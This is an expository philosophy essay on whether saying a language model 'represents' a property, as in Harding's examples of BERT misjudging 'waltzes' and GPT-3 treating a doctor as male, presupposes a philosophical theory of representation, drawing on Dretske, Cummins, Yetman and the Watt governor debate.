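# Whether explanations of neural language models that use the word "represents" presuppose a philosophical account of representation

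## What does it mean to say that a language model represents something?

In cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, often something outside the system. When a pedestrian steps back from an approaching cab, the usual view is that some state in her brain stands for the cab and helps to explain why she moved. Researchers now also use explanations of this kind for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody wrote down the rules these networks use to produce text, so researchers have to work out afterwards what happens inside them, and their findings often rely on the word "represents".

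*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, gives two invented examples of explaining a language model's behaviour by what it represents. In the first, BERT, a model from Google, sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model took the noun "waltzes" for a verb. In the second, GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, is given a sentence in which the doctor told the patient "she was unwell", and it answers that the patient was unwell. When "he" replaces "she", it answers that the doctor was. The suggested explanation is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether anyone can judge such explanations true or false without a philosophical account of representation.

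### From text to activation vectors

A language model takes in a text and predicts a word, which is the next word for GPT-3 and a missing word for BERT. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a large table. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention adjusts each token's list using the lists for other tokens, and another component transforms each list separately. After the last layer, GPT-3 converts the final list into a weight for each token that could come next. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* gives GPT-3's rough dimensions as fifty thousand different tokens, more than ten thousand numbers in each list, and about a hundred layers. Other models differ widely in size.

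The list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is an activation vector. Harding writes it as h(s), where s is the input, and uses it to cut the model in two. Everything before the chosen point is the upstream system, which turns the sentence into h(s). Everything after it is the downstream system, which turns h(s) into the output. In the simplest case, then,

output = Downstream(h(s)), where h(s) = Upstream(s).

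In this simple case, the downstream system's only information about the sentence is h(s). If the model makes a mistake about "waltzes" in the later layers, the mistake results from the numbers in h(s) and what those layers do with them.

The numbers come from training. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, billions of them in GPT-3, to reduce its errors in predicting a huge body of text, and no one decides that a certain number shall mean "noun" or "male". Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that this distinguishes language models from older symbolic AI systems, whose programmers wrote the rules explicitly. A programmer who stores a part of speech in a variable named "part_of_speech" can at least claim to have settled what the variable stands for. No one makes such a decision about an activation vector, so if it represents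 "waltzes" as a verb, something else must make that so.

### A thin sense and an explanatory sense

Many machine-learning researchers use "representation" in a thin sense that covers every activation vector, so they would find it odd to ask whether a language model has representations. This usage is fundamental to the field. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, quote a well-known 2015 paper by LeCun and colleagues that defines deep learning as "representation learning", in which each layer transforms the representation it receives into a slightly more abstract one.

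Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, define the thin sense precisely. A state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing, meaning that the state depends statistically on it and the dependence is not accidental. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents her level of excitement. They consider this loose notion useful because it lets researchers compare activation vectors and study their mathematical properties without first arguing about whether the vectors "really are" representations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, is more critical, and cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that essentially anything causal between a network's input and its output now qualifies, "an utterly vacuous outlook".

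Both views are partly right. Calling activation vectors "representations" is harmless, but the existence of such a vector cannot explain BERT's mistake, because BERT computes one for "waltzes" whether it accepts or rejects the sentence.

A researcher who says that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb is attributing a representation to it in the explanatory sense, meaning a state that stands for something, can misrepresent it, and helps explain what the system does. Harding ties this sense to counterfactual claims of the form "had the system not represented this property, it would have failed at the task."

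Baker and colleagues mention image-recognition networks trained only to name an object's category, such as "chair" or "car". Researchers can use a simple linear formula to read the object's pose, meaning the way it is turned, from activation vectors in the middle layers, but not from the input or output layers. The middle layers plainly represent pose in the thin sense. It is unclear whether they also do so in the explanatory sense, because naming the category doesn't require reporting the pose. The later layers might use the pose, for instance to allow for the viewing angle before choosing a category, or they might discard it. Being able to read the pose from the vectors is compatible with both possibilities. Until somebody finds out which is right, "it represented the chair as lying on its side" is a doubtful explanation of why the network called a chair a table.

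### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

A fuel gauge illustrates the parts of the explanatory sense. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, classes the gauge as a representational system, one whose function is to indicate the state of something else. The needle's position is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. The position's content is what it represents, for example that the tank is half full.

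Suppose that a fuel gauge's needle sticks at the halfway mark while the tank runs nearly dry. The needle's position still has the content "half full", so it misrepresents the tank. A state misrepresents something when it represents that thing as being other than it is. This misrepresentation explains why the driver goes past the last petrol station without stopping.

The thin sense does not allow for this kind of error. A needle that has stopped moving carries no information about the fuel, so by that standard it no longer represents the fuel at all and cannot misrepresent it. People say the gauge is wrong because they still think it is supposed to indicate the fuel level. Baker and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image reaching her eyes. At first she reaches to the left for things on her right, and the natural explanation is that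 her visual system misrepresents where they are. But the states of her visual system depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's do, so they carry just as much information about it.

Harding takes the natural vehicle in a language model to be a pattern of activations, by which she means the whole set of vectors h(s) that the model computes for the various inputs of a task. A mistake can still concern a single sentence, just as the gauge can be wrong on one occasion. The needle represents the fuel level through its whole range of positions, with each position standing for a different level, and only its position on that occasion is wrong. Likewise, BERT would represent parts of speech across many sentences, and the vector for this sentence would misrepresent "waltzes".

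Dretske warns that a thing can have both content and effects without its content contributing to those effects. In his example, a picture of a black horse hides a hole in a wall, but a picture of a white cow would have hidden it just as well. An activation vector always has effects, because the later layers compute with it. Anyone who explains an output by what the vector represents is also claiming that the vector's content matters to those effects.

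### Whether it represents, and what

An account of representation explains what makes a state a representation and what fixes its content. Martínez (2025) gives these two questions separate names in the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*.

The "representational status question" is the question of what makes some states representations when others are not. Many cognitive scientists will say that certain neural activity represents something, but hardly any will say so of a neuron's colour. Tree rings are a harder case. An onlooker can learn a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree uses that information, so Martínez finds it awkward to call the rings representations. Similarly, when a researcher reads a word's part of speech off an activation vector, it remains open whether anything in the model uses that information.

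The "content question" assumes that a state is a representation and asks what it represents. Neuroscientists hold that certain brain cells, called place cells, represent places (at least some of the time) and not days of the week, and an account of representation ought to explain why. The same question arises for a fuel gauge whose needle always sticks at halfway on its way down, so that this position goes together with a tank that is half full or emptier. If the position means "half full or emptier", the gauge was never wrong, so anyone who thinks it was wrong has to explain why the position doesn't mean that.

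The BERT example raises the same difficulty. "Waltzes" can be a verb, as in "she waltzes well". Perhaps the state the researcher has in mind stands for "verb in this sentence", in which case it misrepresents "waltzes". Or perhaps it stands for "word that can serve as a verb", in which case it is correct and the error lies in how later layers use it. These readings place the error in different parts of the model, though the numbers in the vector are the same in both. Theories of content are attempts to explain what would decide between them. Some philosophers think we can settle status and content independently, while others, including Nicholas Shea, treat them together.

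### Parts of a model, and the level of explanation

Saying that a language model represents something doesn't require a view on whether it has a mind. Harding restricts her claims to what she calls subpersonal representations, which belong to components of a system, and Yetman stays neutral on whether language models have beliefs, concepts or understanding. His standard examples are simple, such as a feature detector or the parse tree a system uses to track the structure of a sentence. A fuel gauge represents the level in the tank, and nobody credits it with thoughts. When a researcher says that BERT "judged" a word to be a verb, "judged" is shorthand for a claim about some of BERT's activation vectors and their effects on later layers. Understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a claim to be true of a system.

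A separate question is what a language model as a whole represents, in the way that a city map or a scientific model represents something. Ruyant answers that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions.

Claims about parts still leave several ways to explain the same behaviour, and researchers commonly sort these using three levels distinguished by the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level covers what a machine computes and why. A cash register, for example, adds prices, and addition suits its purpose because the total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till. The algorithmic level covers the steps the machine follows and the form in which it holds the numbers. The register may store prices in decimal or binary digits, for instance, and carry from one column to the next. The implementation level covers the cogs or circuits that do all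 this.

Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. The computational level is the best understood, because developers choose the training objective, and it can be enough to explain some errors. When researchers asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. This is presumably because "30" appears more often in written text, and a system trained to predict text tends to favour what is common. This explanation doesn't refer to any internal state. For Ku and colleagues, the implementation level concerns the network's weights and units. An explanation at that level might trace the multiplications and additions that lead from one activation vector to the next, without mentioning concepts such as nouns or doctors.

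Talk of representation belongs in between, at the algorithmic level. The explanation "BERT took 'waltzes' for a verb and so rejected the sentence" identifies an internal state by what it stands for and describes a step that depends on that state. The thin sense of "represents" provides an algorithmic description only in name. As *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes, someone who declines to interpret a trained network can still call its vectors the representations and its whole computation the algorithm, but will have learned nothing about which properties the vectors represent or what procedure the computation carries out.

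Harding thinks language models probably do represent linguistic properties, but she allows that they may not. In that case, there would be nothing to describe at the algorithmic level. People could explain a model's behaviour only by its task or its arithmetic, and every statement about what it represents would be mistaken.

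## Why would these explanations presuppose an account of representation?

The argument that such explanations depend on an account of representation starts from the sentences about the waltzes and the doctor. Harding invented both episodes and does not claim that her explanations would be correct if the models had behaved this way.

### The two examples

Google trained BERT to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another in a text. Neither task requires it to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, so in Harding's example a researcher attaches a small classifier to BERT and trains the two together on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of sentences labeled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". Researchers call this extra training fine-tuning. The classifier receives only the activation vector that BERT's last layer computes for the first token, and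 turns it into a probability for each label. Information about "waltzes" can therefore affect the result only through that vector.

The fine-tuned model then wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. The researcher suggests that the model judged "waltzes" to be a verb. This would explain the error, because English doesn't allow two tensed verbs side by side in a clause of this kind. If "waltzes" were a verb, the sentence would be ungrammatical in the same way as "John danced sings across the room". On this explanation, the model was wrong about one word and handled the rest of the sentence correctly.

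In the other example, GPT-3 receives a short text with a question and continues it with an answer, without any fine-tuning. The task follows the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-3's developers tested the model on a gendered version of that challenge, but the sentence about the doctor is Harding's own.

When given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell. Who was unwell?", GPT-3 answers "the patient". When "she" is replaced with "he", it answers "the doctor". Neither answer is wrong on its own, since either pronoun could refer to either person, but it is odd that the answer changes with the pronoun. Harding hypothesizes that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male, which would explain why its answers match "he" with the doctor and "she" with the patient.

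She adds that GPT-3 perhaps represents the patient as female too. That alone would explain both answers, even if GPT-3 leaves the doctor's gender open, because "she" would suit the patient and "he" would be left for the doctor. One would therefore expect the same two answers whether GPT-3 assigns a gender to the doctor, to the patient or to both. Finding out which is true requires more evidence, from other sentences or from inside the model, and knowing what to look for.

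### From the explanation to the account

Harding's reasoning takes up only a few paragraphs. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Each explanation accounts for the model's output by a property that the model took something in the input to have, such as being a verb or being male.
2. To respond to such a property as such, while performing a complex linguistic task, is to represent it.
3. Nobody can judge whether the model represented the property without knowing what would count as representing it.
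4. So nobody can judge whether the explanation is true without an account of representation.

A model responds to a property "as such" when it responds to the property itself rather than to something that happens to accompany it. If BERT rejected the sentence because it treated "waltzes" as a verb, we would expect it to have similar trouble with "Mary hummed marches on the bus", where "marches" could also be a verb. A model that had only learned to reject sentences containing "waltzes" would not have this trouble.

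Yetman uses an example from Shea to show why this matters for explanation. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes and in many conditions. An explanation in terms of its nerves and muscles would be different for each route, whereas a representation of the feeder and its surroundings would explain them all.

But a system can respond to a property without representing it. Yetman mentions reflexes, in which a stimulus automatically produces a response, and feedback loops, in which an organism keeps adjusting to what it senses. He reserves "representation" for cases in which a system forms an internal stand-in for some feature of its surroundings and processes the stand-in to determine what to do. So we need a further reason to infer that a model represents a property from the fact that it responds to it. Harding says only that the explanations are "naturally seen as" claims about what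 the model represents. Her reason is that these are complex tasks with no clear non-representational explanations, but rival explanations of the same errors could overturn this claim.

The examples suggest another reason. "Waltzes" is not a verb in John's sentence, and nothing in the other text says that the doctor is a man. A knee jerks in response to a hammer that actually hits it, but BERT can't have responded to the word's being a verb, because it wasn't one. If "verb" belongs in the explanation at all, it seems that something inside BERT must have stood for it. This reason isn't decisive, since reflexes misfire too. A puff of air can make someone blink when nothing is approaching the eye, and the puff is enough to explain the blink. Those who doubt that BERT represents verbs will look for an actual feature of the sentence that, like the puff, set off the response, in this case the rejection.

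A disagreement between two researchers can illustrate the claim that one must know what would count as representing. Suppose they find that they can predict "male" from GPT-3's activation vector for "doctor". One concludes that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male. The other replies that the later layers may ignore this information, as a network that names objects might ignore their pose, and wants to see GPT-3's answer change when someone alters the vector. Repeating the measurement won't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the results and differ over what would make it true that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male.

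Harding observes that researchers who try to "de-bias" a model's internal states implicitly make the same kind of claim as in the doctor example. A researcher who alters the activation vectors until she can no longer predict a doctor's gender from them may have stopped the model representing doctors as male, or may only have made the information harder for her to find. To know which, she needs some idea of what she was trying to remove.

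### What the argument leaves open

Harding uses "representation" in the explanatory sense. She claims that many explanations given by machine-learning researchers need the philosophers' sense of the word, not merely that researchers and philosophers use it differently.

Harding needs the explanations only to be truth-apt, that is, capable of being true or false. They don't have to be true, or even plausible, and she expects that any real explanation of such behaviour would be much more complicated. Truth-aptness is a small assumption, but someone could deny it by treating "GPT-3 represents the doctor as male" as a figure of speech, like "the sea is angry". That may be a good way to describe a storm, but nobody tries to find out whether it is literally true. If the sentence about GPT-3 were similar, there would be no truth for an account of representation to help anyone assess.

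Harding calls the possibility that models represent nothing "error theory", and argues that even discussing it "presupposes an account of representation". Her point applies to sceptics as much as to believers, because someone who denies that BERT represents parts of speech has to be able to say what BERT lacks.

### Four things "presupposes" may mean

The word "presupposes" can express claims of very different strength. Suppose someone explains a boy's rash by saying that he has measles. This explanation might presuppose something about measles in any of these ways:

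- It uses the concept of measles, so nobody can understand it without some grasp of that concept.
- It is true only if there is such a thing as measles.
- Testing it requires a working criterion, such as a list of signs that distinguish measles from other rashes.
- Testing it requires a theory of what measles is, for example that it is an infection with a certain virus.

The claim about theory is false in this case, since doctors diagnosed measles by its signs long before anyone knew about viruses. The other claims are true.

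Harding clearly supports the claim about concepts when she writes that attempts to explain neural models in terms people can understand "often presuppose a notion of a model representing a property". But people can have a notion of something without having a theory of it. For example, most of us have a notion of a game but couldn't define the word.

She is also committed to the claim that representations exist. If models represented nothing, the explanation of BERT's error would be mistaken, however helpful it seemed. But she doesn't ask researchers to assume in advance that models have representations. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) objects that many researchers appear to assume a richer representational status than anyone has established, and that this leaves their methods unfalsifiable and probably spurious. For example, researchers who are certain beforehand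 that BERT represents parts of speech can always blame a failed test on having looked in the wrong layer.

Harding makes a separate claim about testing, that evaluating the explanations "requires an account of what it means for a model to represent a property". This doesn't follow from the fact that the explanations use a notion of representation, because using a notion and checking whether it applies may take different knowledge. The claim is also ambiguous, since "an account of what it means" could be a working criterion or a philosophical theory, and Harding doesn't say outright which she means.

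Harding's proposal favours the working criterion. She insists that the account be operationalisable, meaning that researchers could in principle use it to test for a representation. She then offers three criteria, concerning information, use and misrepresentation, and denies that they are a new theory of representation or a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Philosophers with different theories can adapt them, while language researchers can in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments. The criteria would be no use to those researchers if testing a claim about representation required a complete theory.

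The criteria may not be enough in some cases. Suppose that one of BERT's internal states reliably tracked verbs throughout training but causes an error when BERT processes a very different kind of text, although nothing inside BERT has malfunctioned. Harding notes that some theories would count this as misrepresentation and others usually would not. If the error over "waltzes" arose in this way, two researchers could agree on her criteria and all the evidence and still disagree about whether BERT misrepresented the word. So a working criterion seems to be enough for many tests, but some verdicts still depend on a theory of representation.

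Yetman's approach also shows how far someone can get without a theory. He doubts that anyone can give a conceptual analysis of representation, and he argues nevertheless that language models have representations. On his view, an internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature, so that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour.
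- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

He says that these conditions are jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary.

These conditions are enough to establish that a model represents something, but not that it doesn't. A state of BERT that failed one of them might still represent parts of speech in some other way. A researcher who wants to be able to reject the explanation about "waltzes" therefore needs at least one necessary condition. She also needs to know when a representation is wrong, but Yetman deliberately leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions. He argues that misrepresentation doesn't explain failure on its own, since a driver with an accurate map of Toronto will get lost if she holds it the wrong way round.

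If testing these explanations required an agreed philosophical theory of representation, nobody could test them yet. *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* quotes the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who called the question of what meaning is "probably the second hardest puzzle in philosophy of mind", after consciousness. Shea calls representation a central explanatory tool of the cognitive sciences but says there is not yet a strong consensus about its nature. Scientists have relied on the notion for decades without an agreed theory, so it is hard to believe that they needed one before they could test anything, unless all their tests were worthless.

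Still, scientists may be less sure of their criteria than this suggests. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports four experiments in which neuroscientists and psychologists read short descriptions of brain activity and were asked whether the activity was a representation. They were generally not confident either way. Favela and Machery conclude that scientists are unsure what it takes for brain activity to count as a representation. The result could also mean that the short descriptions left out facts the scientists would want before deciding. But if Favela and Machery are right, researchers who borrow the word "represents" from neuroscience do not get a clear criterion with it.

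### How Harding's wording changed

Harding posted the paper online in June 2023 and revised it that October, after the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* had accepted it. In the 2023 version, Harding claims without qualification that explanations of this kind presuppose a notion of representing. In a later manuscript, Harding says that they "often presuppose" it and describes the tasks as lacking clear non-representational explanations.

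"Often" is an improvement because some explanations of a model's errors, such as Ku and colleagues' explanation of GPT-4's counting errors, don't mention representation. The remark about the tasks gives a reason, which the bare claim lacks, for treating a response to a property as a representation of it. It also makes the argument easier to attack, because critics can now reply with a clear explanation of the waltz error that doesn't use representations. The representational explanation would then no longer be the only one available.

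The abstract also changed. The 2023 version offered philosophers "a novel testing-ground for claims about the nature of representation", while the later one offers them insight into how research on the inner workings of models connects with basic questions in cognitive science. This more modest aim suits criteria that rival theorists are supposed to be able to share. The later manuscript still firmly states that evaluating an explanation requires an account of representation.

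### Cummins's explanatory loan

Philosophers made a similar demand of cognitive science long before language models existed. In *Meaning and Mental Representation*, Cummins (1989) separates the scientific problem of which brain states serve as representations, and in which activities, from the philosophical problem of what it is for any state to represent something. Cummins observes that scientists can and do work on their own problem by treating content as an "explanatory primitive", which their theories use but do not explain.

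When a psychologist explains what someone did by what a state in that person's brain represents, the explanation relies on representation, which nobody has yet explained. Cummins, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls this an "explanatory loan", and he thinks the loan has to be repaid. If no account of representation is consistent with the psychologist's theory, then the theory is, at least in this respect, "ill founded".

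The logician Alfred Tarski showed how to specify the conditions under which each sentence of a suitable language is true. As Cummins points out, Tarski's theory doesn't explain what it is for a word such as "cat" to apply to cats. Similarly, a table pairing BERT's activation vectors with parts of speech could be entirely correct without explaining why the vectors stand for parts of speech, or for anything.

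Cummins's demand differs from Harding's because he thinks scientists can develop and test theories of cognition before anyone has explained representation. If nobody ever explains it, science will fall short of the "thorough intellectual understanding" that he takes it to aim at. This is a reason to want a philosophical theory eventually, but not a reason to think a researcher needs one before testing whether BERT treated a noun as a verb. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, replies that even the eventual need arises only if such explanations work by attributing a special property to the brain, and he denies that they do.

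Cummins also doubts that one account will serve every science. He calls "What is the nature of mental representation?" a "hopelessly unconstrained question", because different theories use representation to explain different things. He thinks philosophers should pick a theory and ask what representation would have to be for that theory to be true and explanatory. He compares this to asking what space must be if general relativity is true. In the doctor example, philosophers would ask what representing must be for "GPT-3 represents the doctor as male" to explain GPT-3's answers. That may differ from what representing is when a brain cell represents a place.

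*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) considers whether existing theories of representation, which philosophers developed for living things, apply to neural networks unchanged, could be adjusted to fit them, or would have to be replaced with a new theory. The paper finds it unlikely that the theories apply unchanged. Most require a state to have causal connections with what it represents and to have acquired the function of carrying information about it through natural selection. GPT-3 learned about doctors from what people wrote about them, and natural selection did not shape it. Philosophers could perhaps adjust the theories to allow for indirect connections and for functions acquired through training, but they would have to show that GPT-3's states are about doctors and not only about how people write about doctors. A new theory would avoid these difficulties,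 but the paper warns that it might have so little in common with theories of the brain that researchers would lose their reason for studying language models with the methods of cognitive science.

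## Could the same errors be explained without saying "represents"?

Harding's argument works only if the two errors can't be clearly explained without representation. If someone could explain them equally well in other terms, researchers could drop the word "represents" and would no longer need to say what representing is. Those terms might be the arithmetic inside the model, the pattern of its inputs and outputs, or the statistics of the text it learned from.

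### Arithmetic, and inputs and outputs

Anyone with GPT-3's parameters could write out the arithmetic behind its answer and show that the weight for "patient" came out higher when the text contained "she". This calculation would include every cause of the output inside the model. Harding accepts that researchers can tell such a "complete low-level story", but she says it reveals very little about how a model handles higher-level properties.

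If "surgeon" replaces "doctor" in the sentence, the numbers differ from the start, and the old calculation doesn't show whether the answer will again depend on the pronoun. Someone has to run the model to find out. Harding says only that these tasks lack "perspicuous" non-representational explanations, so the arithmetic, which is not perspicuous, is not a counterexample.

A description of inputs and outputs is much easier to follow. For the doctor example, it might be that GPT-3 matches "he" with people in traditionally male jobs. For the "waltzes" example, it might be that BERT rejects sentences in which a verb comes directly before a noun that could also be a verb. Both descriptions apply to new sentences without mentioning anything inside the model.

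Whether a summary of GPT-3's answers explains its errors depends on what an explanation has to do. The philosopher Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), contrasts deriving an event from a general law with identifying the parts of a system and how they interact. A true generalisation about GPT-3's answers might count as a law, but only if it would also hold in cases that never arise, which an accidental regularity need not. It is hard to tell whether it would without knowing what produces the pattern. Bechtel thinks most of cognitive science looks for parts and interactions, which a summary of answers leaves out.

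A simple mechanism would be a look-up table, which pairs each input with an output. A system that uses one retrieves its answers instead of working them out. Yetman treats this as the main non-representational alternative for language models. But a table can return only what somebody has put in it, so a printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12.

Yetman cites an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a GPT-type network on transcripts of the board game Othello. At its best, 99.99% of its moves were legal. When they retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the possible games, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal, which a table of memorised games could not have achieved. Patel and Pavlick gave a text-trained GPT model sixty examples that paired colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name new colours. The right name was among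 its three most likely answers 34% of the time. This figure was 36% when they shifted all the pairings systematically, so that memorised pairs would no longer help, and 13% when they paired codes and names at random.

The Othello result is far stronger, but the colour experiment is closer to GPT-3's situation. Yetman concedes that language models sometimes retrieve memorised text. But if a bias about doctors appears in wordings that nobody has written before, it is unlikely to come from a table of whole sentences.

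### Does "doctor" lead to "male", or straight to "he"?

An explanation from word statistics does not need stored sentences. Suppose that "he" appears near "doctor" in GPT-3's training text more often than "she" does. Training could then have produced parameters that favour "doctor" as the referent of "he". This explanation links the two words directly, whereas Harding's includes an intermediate internal state that marks the doctor as male. This state is a gender variable, which can take the value "male" or "female" and can affect much more than pronouns.

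Both explanations fit the two answers in the example. The answer "the patient" hardly needs either, since it is the natural reading whichever pronoun appears: doctors usually tell patients about the patients' health. Oddly, "he" shifts the answer to "the doctor". Either a direct link or a gender variable would produce this shift.

In 2020, GPT-3's developers used a gendered Winograd test that Rudinger and colleagues had published in 2018. Such tests measure whether a model's reading of a sentence changes with the gender of the pronoun. They can establish that a bias exists and how strong it is, but not whether explaining it requires the word "represents", since the model would give the same answers either way.

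Prompts without pronouns could help distinguish a gender variable from a link between "doctor" and "he". A gender variable should affect anything in a text that depends on whether the doctor is a man. A researcher might ask GPT-3 to finish a sentence about the card that the doctor's children bought, and see whether it prefers "Father's Day" to "Mother's Day", or ask which changing room the doctor used. A link between "doctor" and "he" would not affect these answers, so a bias that appeared only with pronouns would count heavily against a gender variable. The researcher should also replace "the patient" with a range of other people, to check that the bias concerns the doctor and not the patient.

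If the bias appeared everywhere, someone who explains it by word statistics could add more links between words, for instance from "doctor" to "Father's Day". The researcher could then try invented words. A prompt might state that in this story "morp" means a man and "tave" means a woman, and continue: "The doctor told the patient that the morp was unwell. Who was unwell?" The training text presumably contains no link between "doctor" and "morp", so direct links give no reason to expect different answers for "morp" and "tave". If the answers differed as they do for "he" and "she", GPT-3 would have to be combining the definitions with something about the doctor's gender.

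The defender might still reply that "morp" leads to "man" in the prompt, and that "man" leads to "doctor" in the training text. On this account, a single intermediate step connects "doctor" with "he", "Father's Day" and the invented word "morp". That step does everything a gender variable was supposed to do, so it is hard to see what the two sides still disagree about.

### Is "danced waltzes" only rare?

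BERT's mistake could also be explained statistically. "Danced waltzes" is an unusual sequence of words, and "danced waltzes across the room" is even more unusual. BERT learned to predict missing words, so its activation vectors probably carry information about how expected each word is. Ungrammatical sentences tend to contain unexpected words, so the classifier may have learned during fine-tuning to treat such words as a sign of a bad sentence. If so, BERT rejected the sentence because it was unusual.

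Rarity is a rival explanation only if it leads to rejection without involving parts of speech. But BERT might have represented "waltzes" as a verb because the word rarely followed "danced" in its training data. Rarity would then explain why BERT misrepresented the word, and Harding's explanation would still hold.

New sentences can help here too:

| Sentence | If BERT mistakes such nouns for verbs | If BERT rejects rare sequences |
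|---|---|---|
| John danced some waltzes across the room. | Accepts it, because "some" marks a noun | Rejects it |
| John danced mazurkas across the room. | Accepts it, because "mazurkas" is hardly ever a verb | Rejects it |
| Mary took walks in the park. | May reject it, because "walks" is often a verb | Accepts it |

Real results would probably be harder to interpret. "Took walks" is common enough that BERT may have learned to treat "walks" as a noun there, so it would prove little if BERT accepted Mary's sentence. The shorter sentence "John danced waltzes" would also be worth testing. If BERT accepted it, that would count against both explanations, and the error might come from combining "waltzes" with "across the room".

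BERT relies on surface cues in at least one other task. Yetman describes a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues in which BERT had to classify whether one sentence follows from another. It tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. A system that does this would infer "the man bit the dog" from "the dog bit the man". BERT did well on common test sets, where this shortcut usually gives the right answer, but failed on sentences where it doesn't. This makes a shortcut in the "waltzes" case more plausible, although the task was different and BERT is now an old model.

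### Do the rivals really avoid representation?

Even if rarity explained BERT's error, BERT might still represent something. To reject sentences for being unusual, it would presumably need an internal state that varies with how unusual a sentence is, and the classifier would have to respond to that state. The explanation would then replace "BERT represents the word as a verb" with "BERT represents the sentence as unusual".

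Yetman considers the same possibility for the word-overlap shortcut. He counts a state that tracks overlap as a representation only if it supports robust behaviour, and he thinks robustness depends on which cases one wants to explain. BERT's behaviour is robust across the common test sets but not across sentences that McCoy and colleagues designed to defeat the shortcut. So the state may count as a representation when we explain why BERT does well on the common tests, but not when we ask whether BERT understands language.

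Yetman gives a similar reply to the suggestion that language models use "fuzzy" tables, which group similar inputs together. A fuzzy English–French table might have no entry for "kitty", but it could match the word's letter pairs with those of "kitten" and return "chaton". He thinks the stored groups plausibly represent features of the input, so a fuzzy table is one way of representing rather than an alternative to it.

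This kind of reply risks turning every successful rival into a representation. One of Yetman's own examples sets a limit on the reply. A driver called Maha has to collect her children from school and has never driven there from where she is. She might use a map, or she might turn right at every opportunity out of habit, in a town where this happens to lead to the school. In the second case, her driving conforms to a rule that she does not represent.

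A direct link between "doctor" and "he" could resemble Maha's habit, in that the parameters favour one word in the presence of another and no state stands for anything. Or it could resemble the fuzzy table's groups. Which comparison is better depends on what representing requires. Researchers can, without settling this, test whether a direct link predicts GPT-3's answers, but they need some criterion for representation to call it a *non-representational* explanation.

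### The Watt governor

Philosophers have had a similar dispute over a much simpler machine, the governor that James Watt designed to keep a steam engine running at a constant speed. In 1995, Timothy van Gelder used it as his main example when he argued that some systems control their behaviour without representing anything. Harding cites him when she says that complex linguistic tasks lack clear non-representational explanations.

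The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. The engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

Van Gelder compares this with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate the necessary change to the valve, make the change and start again. Watt's governor does not go through these steps. Van Gelder describes the movement of its arms with an equation:

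θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, and θ′ and θ″ are that angle's rate of change and acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, the arms' length is l, g is the acceleration due to gravity, r is the friction at the hinges, and n is the gearing constant. When the arms are out from the vertical and holding steady, θ′ and θ″ are zero and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(ln²ω²), so the angle is wider when the engine runs faster. When the arms are not steady, the angle also depends on how they were already moving, and at the same time it changes the engine's speed through the valve.

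It is tempting to say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder gives four reasons not to:

- Standard explanations of the governor "never talk about representations".
- A correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other.
- There isn't even a proper correlation, because the angle lags behind the speed except when the engine runs steadily.
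- The angle and the speed continuously determine each other, which makes representation "the wrong sort of conceptual tool".

Van Gelder considers the point about mutual determination the deepest. Bechtel rejects all four reasons. He thinks it doesn't matter whether engineers use the word, as long as their explanation relies on the arms standing in for the speed. The valve cannot respond to the flywheel's speed directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the linkage could use. The angle of the arms does more than correlate with the speed, because the valve uses it. An angle that lags behind the speed briefly misrepresents it, as representations sometimes do, and a stand-in can affect what it stands in for.

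Both men know how the governor works, and both take a representation to be something that stands in for something else. No measurement of the machine would settle their disagreement, which supports Harding's claim that one has to know what counts as representing. But people could build governors and predict their behaviour without settling it.

Van Gelder's deepest reason applies poorly to her examples. When GPT-3 computes the first word of its answer, the calculation runs one way, from the prompt through the activation vectors to the output. In a longer answer, the model adds each new word to its input, which creates a feedback loop, but every step still begins with a fixed text.

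In 1994, before van Gelder's paper was formally published, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied that devices such as the governor are too simple to support a general conclusion.

 

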